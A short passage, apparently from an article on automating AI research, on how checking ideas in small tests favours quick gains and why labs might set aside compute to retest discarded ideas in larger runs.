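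This method would favour ideas that show gains quickly in small tests. Greenblatt thinks decisions about large experiments are the hardest part of AI research to check automatically, because a lab gets only a few tries. The lab would therefore need to set aside some compute to retest discarded ideas in larger runs. Lim and colleagues' results suggest that today's agents would rarely propose such a change of direction themselves.
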